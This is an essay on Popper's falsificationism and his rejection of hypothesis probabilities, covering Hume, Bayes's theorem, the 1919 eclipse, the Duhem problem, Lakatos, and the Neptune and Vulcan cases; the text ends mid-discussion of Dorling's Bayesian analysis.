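# Popper's falsificationism and its refusal to give hypotheses a probability

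## The problem Popper was answering: induction and the probability of hypotheses

Falsificationism is the view that scientific reasoning consists in trying to refute hypotheses, never in establishing them or making them probable. Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Viennese philosopher who later taught at the London School of Economics, developed it in the early 1930s. Nearly everyone agrees that a failed prediction counts against a hypothesis. It is harder to accept Popper's further claim that a successful prediction, however surprising, never makes a hypothesis more likely to be true. He came to this claim through an old problem about induction, and it makes little sense without that background.

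### Hume's argument

In a deductive inference, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If all swans are white and the bird on the lake is a swan, then the bird is white, and accepting the premises while denying the conclusion is a contradiction. But the conclusion adds nothing to what the premises already contain.

The conclusion of an inductive inference goes beyond its premises. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, defines inductive inference as the passage from singular statements, such as reports of observations, to universal ones, such as hypotheses and theories. His example is the step from observing many white swans to concluding that all swans are white. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, also counts the smaller step to the next case, such as concluding that the next loaf of bread will nourish people because similar-looking bread has done so far.

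The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reasoning takes people from cases they have observed to cases they have not, first in his *Treatise* of 1739 and more briefly in the *Enquiry* of 1748. He accepted that people make this inference and would be mad not to, but he wanted to know what argument supports it. The relevant part of the *Enquiry*, which is online as Luminarium's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, divides all reasoning into two kinds and considers whether either can provide that argument.

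In demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry and arithmetic, denying the conclusion produces a contradiction. Such reasoning cannot establish that the course of nature will stay the same, because supposing that it changes involves no contradiction. Hume imagines something falling from the clouds that resembles snow in every way except that it tastes of salt or feels like fire. The description is intelligible, so no demonstration can rule it out.

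The other kind of reasoning, which Hume calls moral or probable, argues from experience about matters of fact. All such arguments, he says, suppose that the future will resemble the past. Its past success cannot justify this supposition, because expecting that success to continue already assumes it. Hume notes that people rely on a hundred uniform trials far more than on one, but he can find no reasoning that would let them draw a conclusion from the hundred that they could not draw from the one.

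Philosophers have disagreed over the details of this argument, especially over the principle that nature is uniform, which is hard to state in a form that is both true and useful. The disagreement matters less than it might seem because, as Henderson points out, Hume's question can be asked without the principle: what argument, of either kind, leads from past loaves of bread to the next one? Hume answered that no argument does, and that people expect what they have met before because of custom, a habit of the mind.

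Popper accepted all this and recast the argument slightly. Suppose there were a principle of induction, a statement which, added to the premises, made an inductive inference logically acceptable. The principle cannot be a truth of logic, or inductive inferences would be deductive and there would be no problem. So it must be a universal statement about the world. If people know it from experience, they must have reached it by induction, which requires a second principle to justify that step, then a third to justify the second, and so on without end. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, finds that Popper changed the argument from a circle to a regress in his drafts of 1930–33. Popper feared that critics would dismiss a circular formulation as a trick of self-reference, like the sentence "This sentence is false".

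Popper also argued that if a principle of induction validated the inference to a theory, then any theory reached that way that turned out false would make the principle false too. Science has discarded many theories, so the principle would have been refuted long ago unless its defenders made it irrefutable. Popper thought this amounted to claiming knowledge of the world before all experience, as the German philosopher Immanuel Kant had done in reply to Hume, and he did not think Kant had succeeded.

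### The retreat to probability

This last argument of Popper's works only against a principle that guarantees true conclusions. An occasional failure would not refute a principle that made its conclusions only probable, because improbable things sometimes happen. Hume's first point also looks weaker against this more modest principle. Nobody can demonstrate that the next loaf will nourish, but perhaps someone can demonstrate that it very probably will, given all the loaves so far.

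Most of those who took Hume seriously turned to probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in his *Treatise on Probability* of 1921, treated the support that evidence gives a hypothesis as a probability. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics in Berlin, held that scientific statements can only reach degrees of probability between truth and falsity. Working scientists said similar things. Popper quotes the physicist James Jeans, who wrote in 1934 that the predictions of quantum theory agreed so well with observation that the odds were enormously in favour of the theory having some correspondence with reality. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys (1939) and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1950) later built the most elaborate systems of this kind, and both argued that a theory of probability has to allow for learning from experience.

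Hume anticipated the retreat to probability in an anonymous *Abstract* of his *Treatise*, published in 1740. He wrote that even probable arguments could not show that the future must conform to the past, since they all assume it. The pamphlet was forgotten until Keynes and the economist Piero Sraffa republished it in 1938. By then Popper, who did not know of it, had made much the same objection. He argued that if we attach a probability to the conclusion, the statement assigning that probability also needs a justification.

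### What "probable" can mean

Whether the retreat succeeds depends partly on what a probability is, and the word has at least three meanings that people easily run together.

A probability may be a frequency. In that case, saying that a die has a 1/6 probability of showing a two means that about a sixth of the throws in a long run show a two. This is a claim about the die and its throws, and it is true or false whatever anyone believes. Reichenbach hoped to treat the probability of hypotheses in the same way. The difficulty is to say what the long run consists of for a hypothesis such as Newton's law of gravitation, which is not one trial in a series.

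A probability may instead be a logical relation between statements. Keynes, Jeffreys and Carnap held that, given evidence e and hypothesis h, there is a fact about how strongly e supports h, just as there is a fact about whether e implies h, regardless of anyone's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a small example of Carnap's approach. Three things, a, b and c, each either have a property F or lack it, so there are eight possible worlds. Carnap first gives equal weight to each possible number of Fs (none, one, two or three, so 1/4 each), then divides each quarter equally among the worlds with that number. Before any observation, the probability that c is F is 1/2. The worlds where a is F have a total weight of 1/2, and the worlds where both a and c are F have a weight of 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. Observing that a is F therefore supports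 the claim that the unobserved c is F, raising its probability to 2/3.

However, someone else could give each of the eight worlds the same weight, 1/8. The probability that c is F then stays at 1/2 whatever we find out about a, so we learn nothing about new cases from old ones. Both weightings obey the rules of probability. Carnap preferred his own as simple and natural, but these are not obviously logical reasons, so Hume's question remains, now as a question about how to choose the weights.

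Giving equal weight to every possibility does not settle it either, because the answer depends on whether the weights are spread evenly over, say, lengths or areas. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube has a side of at most half a foot seems to be 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to one square foot, and the small ones are exactly those with a face of at most a quarter of a square foot, which suggests 1/4. By volume, the answer is 1/8.

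The remaining reading takes a probability as a person's degree of belief. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who said he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, developed it in the 1920s, as did the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Roughly, to believe something to degree 0.4 is to regard 0.4 as the fair price for a bet that pays 1 if it is true. Ramsey and de Finetti held that a person's degrees of belief must at least be consistent with one another. A person who gives 0.4 to rain tomorrow and 0.4 to no rain would sell a bet on each at that price, take in 0.8 and pay out 1 whatever the weather. To avoid such sure losses, degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. Beyond that, strict followers of de Finetti ask only that people revise their beliefs properly when evidence comes in, and they allow two people to start with very different degrees of belief.

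Popper agreed that people feel more or less confident in hypotheses, and that their confidence probably depends on how the hypotheses have fared in tests. But he regarded this confidence as a matter for psychology, and denied that it gave a hypothesis an objective probability that could measure how acceptable it is.

### Bayes's theorem

The rule for revising a probability in light of evidence goes back to Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in the 1760s, after his death. Henderson mentions that Bayes may have written it in direct response to Hume's *Enquiry*.

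Write p(h) for the probability of a hypothesis h, and p(h|e) for its probability given the evidence e. By definition, p(h|e) is the probability that h and e are both true, divided by p(e). In the same way, p(e|h) is the probability that both are true, divided by p(h). So the probability of both is p(h) × p(e|h), and putting this into the first definition gives the theorem:

p(h|e) = p(h) × p(e|h) / p(e)

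The prior probability of the hypothesis, p(h), is its probability before the evidence. The result, p(h|e), is its posterior probability. The likelihood, p(e|h), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and it's easy to confuse with the posterior. If a disease is rare, the probability of a positive test given the disease may be high while the probability of the disease given a positive test is low.

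For example, an urn holds either only white balls (hypothesis h) or equal numbers of white and black balls (hypothesis k). Someone has reason to think k is more likely, so she gives h a prior of 0.2 and k a prior of 0.8. She draws a ball three times, putting it back each time, and all three draws are white.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of three whites | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
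| h: all white | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| k: half white | 0.8 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The two products add up to 0.3, which is p(e), and dividing each product by 0.3 gives the posteriors. The hypothesis h began as the less likely one but is now twice as likely as its rival. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 1 divided by 1/8, or 8. It measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other, whatever their priors. The prior odds of h to its rival were 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 8 gives posterior odds of 2 to 1.

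After ten white balls in a row, the posterior of h is about 0.996, and it never reaches 1 however many more are drawn. A single black ball takes it to 0, since h gives that result no probability. This is what the inductivist wanted, a hypothesis that grows more probable as evidence comes in without becoming certain. But the posterior depends on the prior. If she had started with 0.02 for h, three white balls would have raised it only to about 0.14, and if she had started with 0, no run of white balls would have raised it. The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent and that the urn has one of two known mixtures, and it is unclear how much of nature is like that.

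Bayes's theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability, and nobody disputes it, including Popper. The disagreement is over whether a scientific theory has a probability to put into the theorem and, if so, where that number would come from.

### Popper in 1934

Popper's doctorate, in 1928, was on method in the psychology of thinking, and a year later he qualified to teach mathematics and physics in secondary schools. As a young man he had been impressed by the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which measured how far starlight bends as it passes the sun. Einstein's theory of gravity had predicted a specific amount, and a different result would have counted against it. Popper could find no comparable test of the psychoanalysis of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, which seemed to him able to explain any behaviour.

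Popper's book *Logik der Forschung* came out in Vienna in autumn 1934, with 1935 on the title page. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, many of its arguments were aimed at the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of claims that experience could not check. They had at first proposed that a statement means something only if observation could verify it. Popper replied that no set of observations verifies a universal law, so the rule would exclude physics along with metaphysics. Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, was willing to say that laws of nature are not genuine statements, so Hume's problem does not arise. Popper's chief opponent on the probability of hypotheses in 1934 was Reichenbach. The 1959 English edition keeps the original text and adds notes and appendices, in which Popper argues against Jeffreys and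 Carnap's later views.

Popper was willing to give up more than these opponents were. Reichenbach also thought Hume's argument could not be answered, yet he kept induction and later defended it as a reasonable gamble, like a fisherman casting a net in waters where nobody knows whether there are fish. Norton believes that science cannot do without induction and that Popper's project was bound to fail, but he still judges it more rigorous than Reichenbach's response, because if induction has no justification, one should see whether science can manage without it.

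Popper's position consists of three claims. First, scientists propose hypotheses and deduce predictions from them, and a false prediction refutes the hypothesis by modus tollens, an ordinary rule of deductive logic. Second, a hypothesis gains what he calls corroboration when it survives severe tests, meaning tests it would probably have failed if it were false. Corroboration is a record of the hypothesis's performance so far and gives it no probability of being true. Third, Popper writes at the start of his tenth chapter that "the whole problem of the probability of hypotheses is misconceived", because he thinks we should ask what tests a hypothesis has withstood.

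## How a test refutes a hypothesis

Popper explains prediction with the example of a thread. Suppose an experimenter's hypothesis is that any thread breaks when it carries more than the greatest weight that threads of its kind can bear. She hangs 2 lb on a thread that can bear at most 1 lb. Together with these two facts, which Popper calls the initial conditions, the hypothesis implies that the thread will break. She needs both the hypothesis and the initial conditions to make this prediction, because the hypothesis isn't about any particular thread, and the facts alone don't settle what an overloaded thread will do.

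If the thread breaks, she cannot deduce that her hypothesis is true, since false hypotheses often have true consequences. The hypothesis that every thread breaks under any weight, for example, would have given the same prediction. If the thread holds, she can deduce that at least one of the premises behind her prediction is false. Let t be all of those premises together and p the prediction. If t implies p, and p is false, then t is false. This is modus tollens, and it involves no induction.

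Strictly, the failed prediction refutes t as a whole, the hypothesis together with the initial conditions, so she may only have picked up the wrong thread or misread the scale. She can check both in a minute, but most predictions in physics rest on many more assumptions, which makes it much harder to tell which one has failed.

### Universal and existential statements

Falsificationism rests on the fact that observations can refute a universal statement but cannot prove it. "All swans are white" covers every swan at any place and time, so no finite list of white swans implies it, but one black swan contradicts it. This asymmetry holds only when the claim's scope is unlimited. "Nobody now living is over eight feet tall" looks universal, but it is a long list of claims about particular people, and with enough time someone could check them all.

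By contrast, a single black swan verifies the statement "There is a black swan", but nothing can refute it, because nobody can search the whole of space and time. Denying that all swans are white amounts to asserting that there is a swan of another colour, so any law can be rewritten as a denial that something exists. Popper rewrites the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine". He concedes that the logic is therefore symmetrical. The asymmetry arises because scientists test their statements against reports of particular events, which can contradict a universal statement but never imply it.

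An existential statement becomes refutable once someone limits where to look. Anyone can refute "There is a black swan on this lake now" by walking round the lake and finding none. A wider theory can also set these limits. The periodic table implied that there was an element with atomic number 72, but chemists failed to find it until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. They then found it and named it hafnium.

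Some statements mix the two forms. "For every metal there is an acid that dissolves it" cannot be verified, because of the "every", and cannot be refuted either, because an acid nobody has tried might work on the stubborn metal. But not all mixed statements are like this. Popper compares two claims about tossing a coin. "After every head there will be a tail sooner or later" survives any run of heads, as the tail may come as late as it likes. "After every head the next toss is a tail" fails as soon as two heads come up in a row. Critics had taken him to say that all such statements are unfalsifiable, and he replied that it depends on whether the "there is" has a limit. (Hypotheses about probabilities raise a similar difficulty, since a long enough run of tosses may contain any sequence.)

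Popper excludes unfalsifiable statements, such as the claim about metals and acids, from empirical science and calls them metaphysical, but unlike the Vienna Circle he does not consider them meaningless. "Every event has a cause" is unfalsifiable, and he neither accepts nor rejects it. He replaces it with a rule of method, that scientists should never stop looking for laws that explain events. He also grants that metaphysical ideas, such as atomism, have helped science, and later adds in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) that nearly all scientific theories began as myths. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that Copernicus's sun-centred system had no testable consequences at first and became scientific when astronomers found some. But he thinks nobody can claim that observation supports an idea until someone finds a way to test it.

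### What a hypothesis rules out

Popper defines falsifiability in terms of basic statements, the reports that can contradict a hypothesis. A basic statement reports an observable event at a definite place and time, such as "There is a raven here now". In the thread experiment, the basic statement that would contradict the hypothesis is "A thread that can bear 1 lb is holding 2 lb here, now".

No basic statement follows from a universal hypothesis alone. "All swans are white" implies only conditional statements, such as "If there is a swan in this room, it is white", and does not imply that any swans exist. These conditionals are true of every place without a swan. Popper points out that if they counted as tests, all the places without swans would overwhelmingly support "All swans are white", and would support "All swans are black" just as much.

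The potential falsifiers of a hypothesis are the basic statements it rules out, and a hypothesis is falsifiable if it has any. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has none. A self-contradictory theory rules out every basic statement but also implies every one of them, so it is useless. Popper complained that psychoanalysis had no potential falsifiers. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, the redirection of an impulse into something admirable. A follower of Adler could attribute both to feelings of inferiority.

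Some hypotheses have more potential falsifiers than others. A circle is an ellipse with equal axes, so "All planets move in circles" implies "All planets move in ellipses", but not the reverse. Popper adds a more general version of each, about all heavenly bodies that move in closed orbits. The table shows how four possible observations would affect each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Planet on a flattened ellipse | Planet on an egg-shaped orbit | Comet on a flattened ellipse | Comet on an egg-shaped orbit |
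| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All heavenly bodies move in circles | refuted | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| All planets move in circles | refuted | refuted | stands | stands |
| All heavenly bodies move in ellipses | stands | refuted | stands | refuted |
| All planets move in ellipses | stands | refuted | stands | stands |

A hypothesis that covers more bodies, or describes their paths more precisely, can fail in more ways. Every falsifiable hypothesis has infinitely many potential falsifiers, so counting these cannot show which hypothesis is more testable. Popper instead calls one hypothesis more testable than another when it rules out everything the other does and more. The first hypothesis in the table is therefore the most testable and the last is the least. The other two cannot be ranked against each other, since each rules out something that the other allows.

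This leaves many pairs of hypotheses without a ranking, so Popper also uses a second measure, the number of observations needed to contradict a hypothesis. Any three positions of a planet lie on a circle unless they are in a straight line, so it generally takes a fourth to refute the claim that the orbit is circular. It takes five positions to fix an ellipse, so if the first five fit one, it takes at least a sixth to refute the claim that the orbit is elliptical. The claim about circles is easier to refute on both measures, and Popper counts this in its favour, because a hypothesis that rules out more gives us more information about the world. He calls the amount a hypothesis rules out its content, and later ties content to improbability.

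### Accepting that a hypothesis has failed

Whether a hypothesis is falsifiable depends only on its logical relation to possible reports, so a hypothesis can be falsifiable without ever failing a test. "All planets move in ellipses" would be falsifiable even if it were true. To falsify a hypothesis, scientists must accept a basic statement that contradicts it.

Popper denies that observation can prove a basic statement. Even "Here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone sees, because "glass" and "water" name things that behave in certain regular ways, and the speaker has not checked all of them. Someone who doubts the statement can test the liquid, then test the test, and so on with no natural end. The German philosopher Jakob Fries had argued in the early nineteenth century that we must either accept some statements as dogma, go on justifying statements forever, or let sense experience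 justify them. Fries chose experience. Popper replied that an experience may lead someone to accept a statement but cannot justify it, any more than thumping the table can. In practice, scientists stop testing at statements that are easy to check and on which they expect to agree. If they disagree, they keep testing. Popper admits this is a kind of dogmatism but thinks it harmless because anyone may reopen the question.

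A single odd report is not enough to refute a hypothesis. Popper requires a reproducible effect, described by a low-level hypothesis about what happens in certain circumstances, and that hypothesis must itself have passed tests. One of his examples is the experiment in which the physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium then supposed to carry light, and found none. Dayton Miller, who had confirmed that result with Morley, reported a positive one from Mount Wilson in the 1920s. Later tests were negative again, and physicists put Miller's result down to some unknown source of error. An effect can count as reproducible even if nobody has yet reproduced it. Popper says a family of white ravens in the New York zoo would refute "All ravens are black", because anyone could go and look.

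The obvious objection is that refutation now rests on convention. The French physicists Henri Poincaré and Pierre Duhem, and the German philosopher Hugo Dingler, thought that scientists choose their laws largely for simplicity and can keep any law they like. If scientists also choose which reports to accept, they can save a law by rejecting any reports that contradict it. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, came close to allowing this when he wrote that if an observation report conflicts with the system, scientists may change the system or delete the report.

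Popper replies that conventionalists decide to accept the law itself, whereas he lets scientists decide only about particular events, and deductive logic then settles whether the law survives. He compares the scientists to a jury, which answers a definite question of fact under fixed rules before the judge applies the law to its answer. The verdict may be mistaken, and a higher court may quash it, but that does not make it arbitrary. He says Neurath likewise needed rules for deleting reports, because without them anyone could defend any system.

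I think this reply answers the charge that refutation is arbitrary, but it means that refutation is never final. Popper accepts this, writing that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". Reproducible effects also remain a difficulty, because a physicist who accepts one expects the next repetition to go like the earlier ones, which looks much like the inductive step Popper wanted to do without. He can answer that physicists accept the effect only provisionally, as they accept everything else. Whether that is enough depends on what they may conclude when a hypothesis passes its tests.

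### The eclipse of 1919

The test that had impressed the young Popper compared three predictions of how far a ray of light bends when it just grazes the sun. General relativity implied 1.75 arcseconds, roughly the width of a coin seen from three kilometres away. If light had weight but space were not curved, the ray would bend half as much, 0.87 arcseconds. If gravity did not affect light, it would not bend at all. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, stress that Einstein's theory had no adjustable quantities that could be used to change its prediction afterwards.

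Stars near the sun are visible only during a total eclipse. Astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed sun and compared the images with night-time photographs of the same stars, taken months earlier or later. The eclipse of 29 May 1919 was unusually good for this because it was long and the sun stood in front of a bright star cluster, the Hyades. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised two expeditions. Two astronomers from his observatory at Greenwich took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil. The Cambridge astronomer Arthur Eddington and the clockmaker Edwin Cottingham took one to Principe, an island off West Africa.

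*Not Only Because of Theory* (Kennefick 2007) quotes a story Eddington later told about Dyson explaining the three possible results to Cottingham. Cottingham gathered that a bigger deflection would be more exciting and asked what it would mean if they got double Einstein's figure. Dyson replied, "Eddington will go mad, and you will have to come home alone."

*The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) gives the measured values and their errors, along with those from a 1979 re-measurement of the Sobral plates. The last three columns show how far each value is from each prediction, in multiples of that value's error.

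| Measurement | Deflection in arcseconds | From 0 | From 0.87 | From 1.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sobral, 1919 | 1.98 ± 0.16 | 12.4 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Principe, 1919 | 1.61 ± 0.40 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Sobral plates, re-measured in 1979 | 1.87 ± 0.13 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

The Sobral measurement was a severe test in Popper's sense. If the half-deflection had been correct, the Sobral telescope could have given 1.98 arcseconds only by being off by about seven times its stated error, so Einstein's prediction would almost certainly have failed there. Principe, where clouds hid most of the stars, was a much weaker test, since its result differed from the half-deflection by less than twice its stated error.

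Popper says less formally that a successful prediction counts in a theory's favor only if, without the theory, we would have expected a result that contradicts it. He wrote that everyone before Einstein would have expected no deflection of starlight, but admitted in a footnote that this was a slight oversimplification, since an older theory could explain about half of the deflection.

The severity of a test depends on what else might be true. The Sobral measurement distinguished Einstein's prediction of 1.75 arcseconds from the Newtonian 0.87, but a rival theory that predicted 1.9 would also have passed. Kennefick concedes that the eclipse was not a very stringent test of relativity, but holds that it gave good grounds for preferring Einstein's theory to Newton's near a massive body like the sun.

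The table leaves out the second telescope at Sobral, whose plates the astronomers discarded. According to Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, these gave 0.93 or 1.52 arcseconds, depending on the analysis, and 0.93 is close to the half-deflection. The Greenwich team analysed the Sobral plates under Dyson, who was sceptical of Einstein's theory and distrusted this telescope because he suspected errors he could not measure. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the discarded plates were as good as the others and that Eddington, who admired the theory, had been biased, but Eddington did not make the choice. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reanalysed all the data and found that the 1919 analysis was sound and the 1980 one was not.

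Dyson's team had still rejected a report that might have counted against Einstein. Their decision is defensible because later work could have shown it to be wrong. If the telescope was at fault, a better instrument at another eclipse should find the full deflection, and American astronomers found it in Australia in 1922. Until then, Dyson himself did not rule out a hidden error in the 1919 results.

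### Rules against rescuing a hypothesis

Popper wants to forbid untestable defenses of a theory, which he calls conventionalist stratagems. He lists four: adding an assumption, changing a definition, questioning the experimenter's competence or honesty, and questioning the theorist's cleverness. Logic does not rule out any of these, so Popper proposes rules of method, all governed by the principle that scientific procedure must not protect any statement from falsification.

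Popper accepts an added assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. When Uranus strayed from the path calculated from Newton's laws, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Popper contrasts this with Marxism, whose early predictions about the coming revolution he considered testable and false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that Marxists blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism without saying which actions had saved it or what should happen next.

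Popper allows scientists to assume that a single measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake. But he requires anyone who changes a definition to treat the result as a new theory and test it again. The German philosopher Hans Cornelius held that melting at about 335°C was part of what "lead" means, so a metal with a different melting point would not be lead. Popper answers that the statement "lead melts at about 335°C" is about the element with atomic number 82, whatever anyone calls it, and could turn out to be false.

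The rule about added assumptions is harder to apply than these cases suggest. In 1934 Popper's example of a bad assumption was the proposal by the physicists George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that objects contract as they move through the ether. It explained why Michelson and Morley had detected no motion through the ether, but Popper said it had no testable consequences of its own. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that this was wrong. Popper accepted the correction and claimed instead that the proposal was less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity, which makes being ad hoc a matter of degree.

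When scientists doubt an experimenter, Popper requires them to accept a repeatable experiment or answer it with a counter-experiment. General relativity fits this rule badly. The theory also implied that light leaving the sun should be slightly reddened, and by 1918 the astronomers Charles St. John and John Evershed had looked for the effect and decided the evidence was against it. In a letter that Kennefick quotes, Eddington called this "rather a severe blow". St. John changed his mind after the success of the eclipse measurements, although nobody measured the reddening unambiguously until the 1960s. Anyone applying Popper's rule strictly in 1918 would have had good reason to consider Einstein's theory refuted before the eclipse expeditions sailed.

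## Which assumption a failed prediction refutes

The astronomers who looked for Einstein's reddening in 1918 had to assume both general relativity and their own understanding of how gas moves in the sun's atmosphere, because gas moving towards or away from the earth also shifts the colour of its light. An assumption like the second, which people need for a prediction but are not trying to test, is called an auxiliary hypothesis. As with the thread, a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one auxiliary hypothesis is false.

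Duhem argued in 1906, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. One of his examples is Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and most physicists thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted a whole group of propositions, including Newton's assumptions about how matter attracts the particles. Someone committed to the particle theory could have looked for different assumptions to go with it. In 1905 Einstein reintroduced particles of light, though they were not much like Newton's.

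If a prediction derived from a hypothesis h and one auxiliary assumption a fails, then only h is false, only a is false, or both are. Duhem added that a physicist who blames one proposition implicitly accepts all the others, so the conclusion is only as justified as the physicist's confidence in them (quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*).

Duhem was writing about physics, where even reading an instrument presupposes much theory, and he thought the good sense of physicists would settle most cases in time. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), holding that people can keep any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that even the laws of logic are open to revision. Philosophers often treat the two views as one, the Duhem–Quine thesis, but Quine's is much stronger. Duhem's follows from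 elementary logic, while Quine's requires that a suitable set of other beliefs always exists. Grünbaum objected that nobody had shown this, unless people may save a statement by changing what its words mean.

### Holding the rest fixed

Popper accepted Duhem's logic. In 1934 he wrote that scientists often can rely only on instinct, informed by earlier tests, to decide which part of a failed system to change. He also warned that the part that seems least doubtful may be the one at fault. In 1905 Einstein gave up the assumption that all observers agree on whether two distant events are simultaneous, which hardly any physicist would have suspected before then.

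Popper later answered in *Conjectures and Refutations* that scientists provisionally treat everything except the hypothesis under test as unproblematic "background knowledge". This works best when two rival systems differ only in the hypothesis at issue. Astronomers tested Einstein's and Newton's predictions for the 1919 eclipse with the same telescopes, photographs and temperature corrections, so the shared assumptions about these could not explain why one prediction fitted the Sobral measurement and the other did not. A faulty telescope could still have made the wrong prediction fit. Scientists can also test any piece of background knowledge they come to doubt, while holding other things fixed.

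When scientists keep a hypothesis and change an auxiliary assumption instead, Popper's rule about testability excludes some changes, but it does not identify the faulty assumption and may permit several different changes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper also recognised that scientists keep a theory despite failed predictions when no rival predicts better. That is sensible, but it means that a failed prediction alone is not enough reason to stop using a theory.

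*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (*Synthese*, 2010), a more recent defence of Popper's position, argues that auxiliary hypotheses have test records of their own, so scientists can compare how well corroborated each assumption is and use the comparison to guide what they do. It concludes that a Popperian is no worse off than a Bayesian. The comparison helps when a well-tested theory is tested with an untried instrument, but it helps less when every assumption has a long record of success, as in some of the hardest cases in the history of astronomy.

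### Lakatos's research programmes

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who became Popper's colleague in London, treated protecting theories as part of good science. In his view scientists work in research programmes rather than testing single hypotheses. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members agree to keep and a protective belt of auxiliaries that they adjust when predictions fail. The hard core of Newton's programme was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The belt included the list of known planets, their masses, and the theory of how air bends light on its way to a telescope.

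Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from its calculated path. A Newtonian supposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When telescopes find nothing, he suggests that the new planet is too small for them to detect and asks for a bigger telescope. When that finds nothing either, he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet and asks for a satellite to find the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Each suggestion is testable, and Newton's laws survive all the failures.

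Lakatos therefore judges a programme by how it develops over time. A change is progressive if it predicts something new, and the programme makes empirical progress if some of these predictions come true. A programme is degenerating when its members only adjust the protective belt after each surprise to catch up with facts that others have discovered. In his view, scientists do better to work on a progressive programme than on a degenerating rival.

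Lakatos set no limit on how long scientists may stay with a degenerating programme, since it may recover. He required only that they be honest about its record. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit forbids nothing, since any stubborn scientist can say that the recovery is still to come. Any time limit would be arbitrary, and some past programmes would have recovered after it. Mayo notes that Lakatos also conceded that scientists can defend any hard core progressively, given enough ingenuity. Lakatos described how scientists shift the blame for a failed prediction from one assumption to another, but he gave no reason to think that they end up blaming the right one.

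### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers twice found a planet deviating from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, and both times they responded in the same way. The first was Uranus, Popper's example of a good response to a failed prediction. Urbain Le Verrier in France and, independently, John Couch Adams in Cambridge assumed that Newton's law was right and used the deviations to calculate the position of an unknown planet. Le Verrier sent his result to the Berlin observatory, where Johann Galle found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within about one degree of the predicted place.

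The other planet was Mercury. Its elliptical orbit slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, shifts. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement, but in 1859 Le Verrier reported that a small part was unexplained. Later measurements put it at about 43 arcseconds a century. Le Verrier suggested that one or more unknown bodies were circling the sun inside Mercury's orbit. The same year a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported a dark spot crossing the sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades, watching the face of the sun and photographing the sky during eclipses, but none of the reported sightings was confirmed.

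Vulcan was as good a hypothesis as Neptune by Popper's rule, because it had consequences that astronomers could check and it made the Newtonian system more testable. It was also progressive in Lakatos's sense when Le Verrier proposed it, since it predicted a body nobody had seen. The logic and method were the same in both cases, but astronomers found Neptune and never found Vulcan.

The failed searches counted against a single planet of sufficient mass, but they did not refute Newton's law, because astronomers could still suppose that the matter was spread out in a ring of small bodies. Others were prepared to change the law itself. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which would give the right figure for Mercury. Observations of the moon's motion later ruled this out. Most astronomers left the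 discrepancy unexplained until November 1915, when Einstein derived it from general relativity.

### Dividing the blame by probability

A Bayesian gives the theory and the auxiliary each a prior probability and uses Bayes's theorem to calculate how much a failed prediction lowers each one. The philosopher Jon Dorling did this in 1979 for a historical problem about the moon's motion. The moon seemed to be slowly speeding up, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had apparently explained this from Newton's laws. In the 1850s Adams, who had also calculated Neptune's position, found an error in Laplace's mathematics that left much of the effect unexplained. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter, since this friction slows the earth's rotation and so makes the moon appear to speed up.

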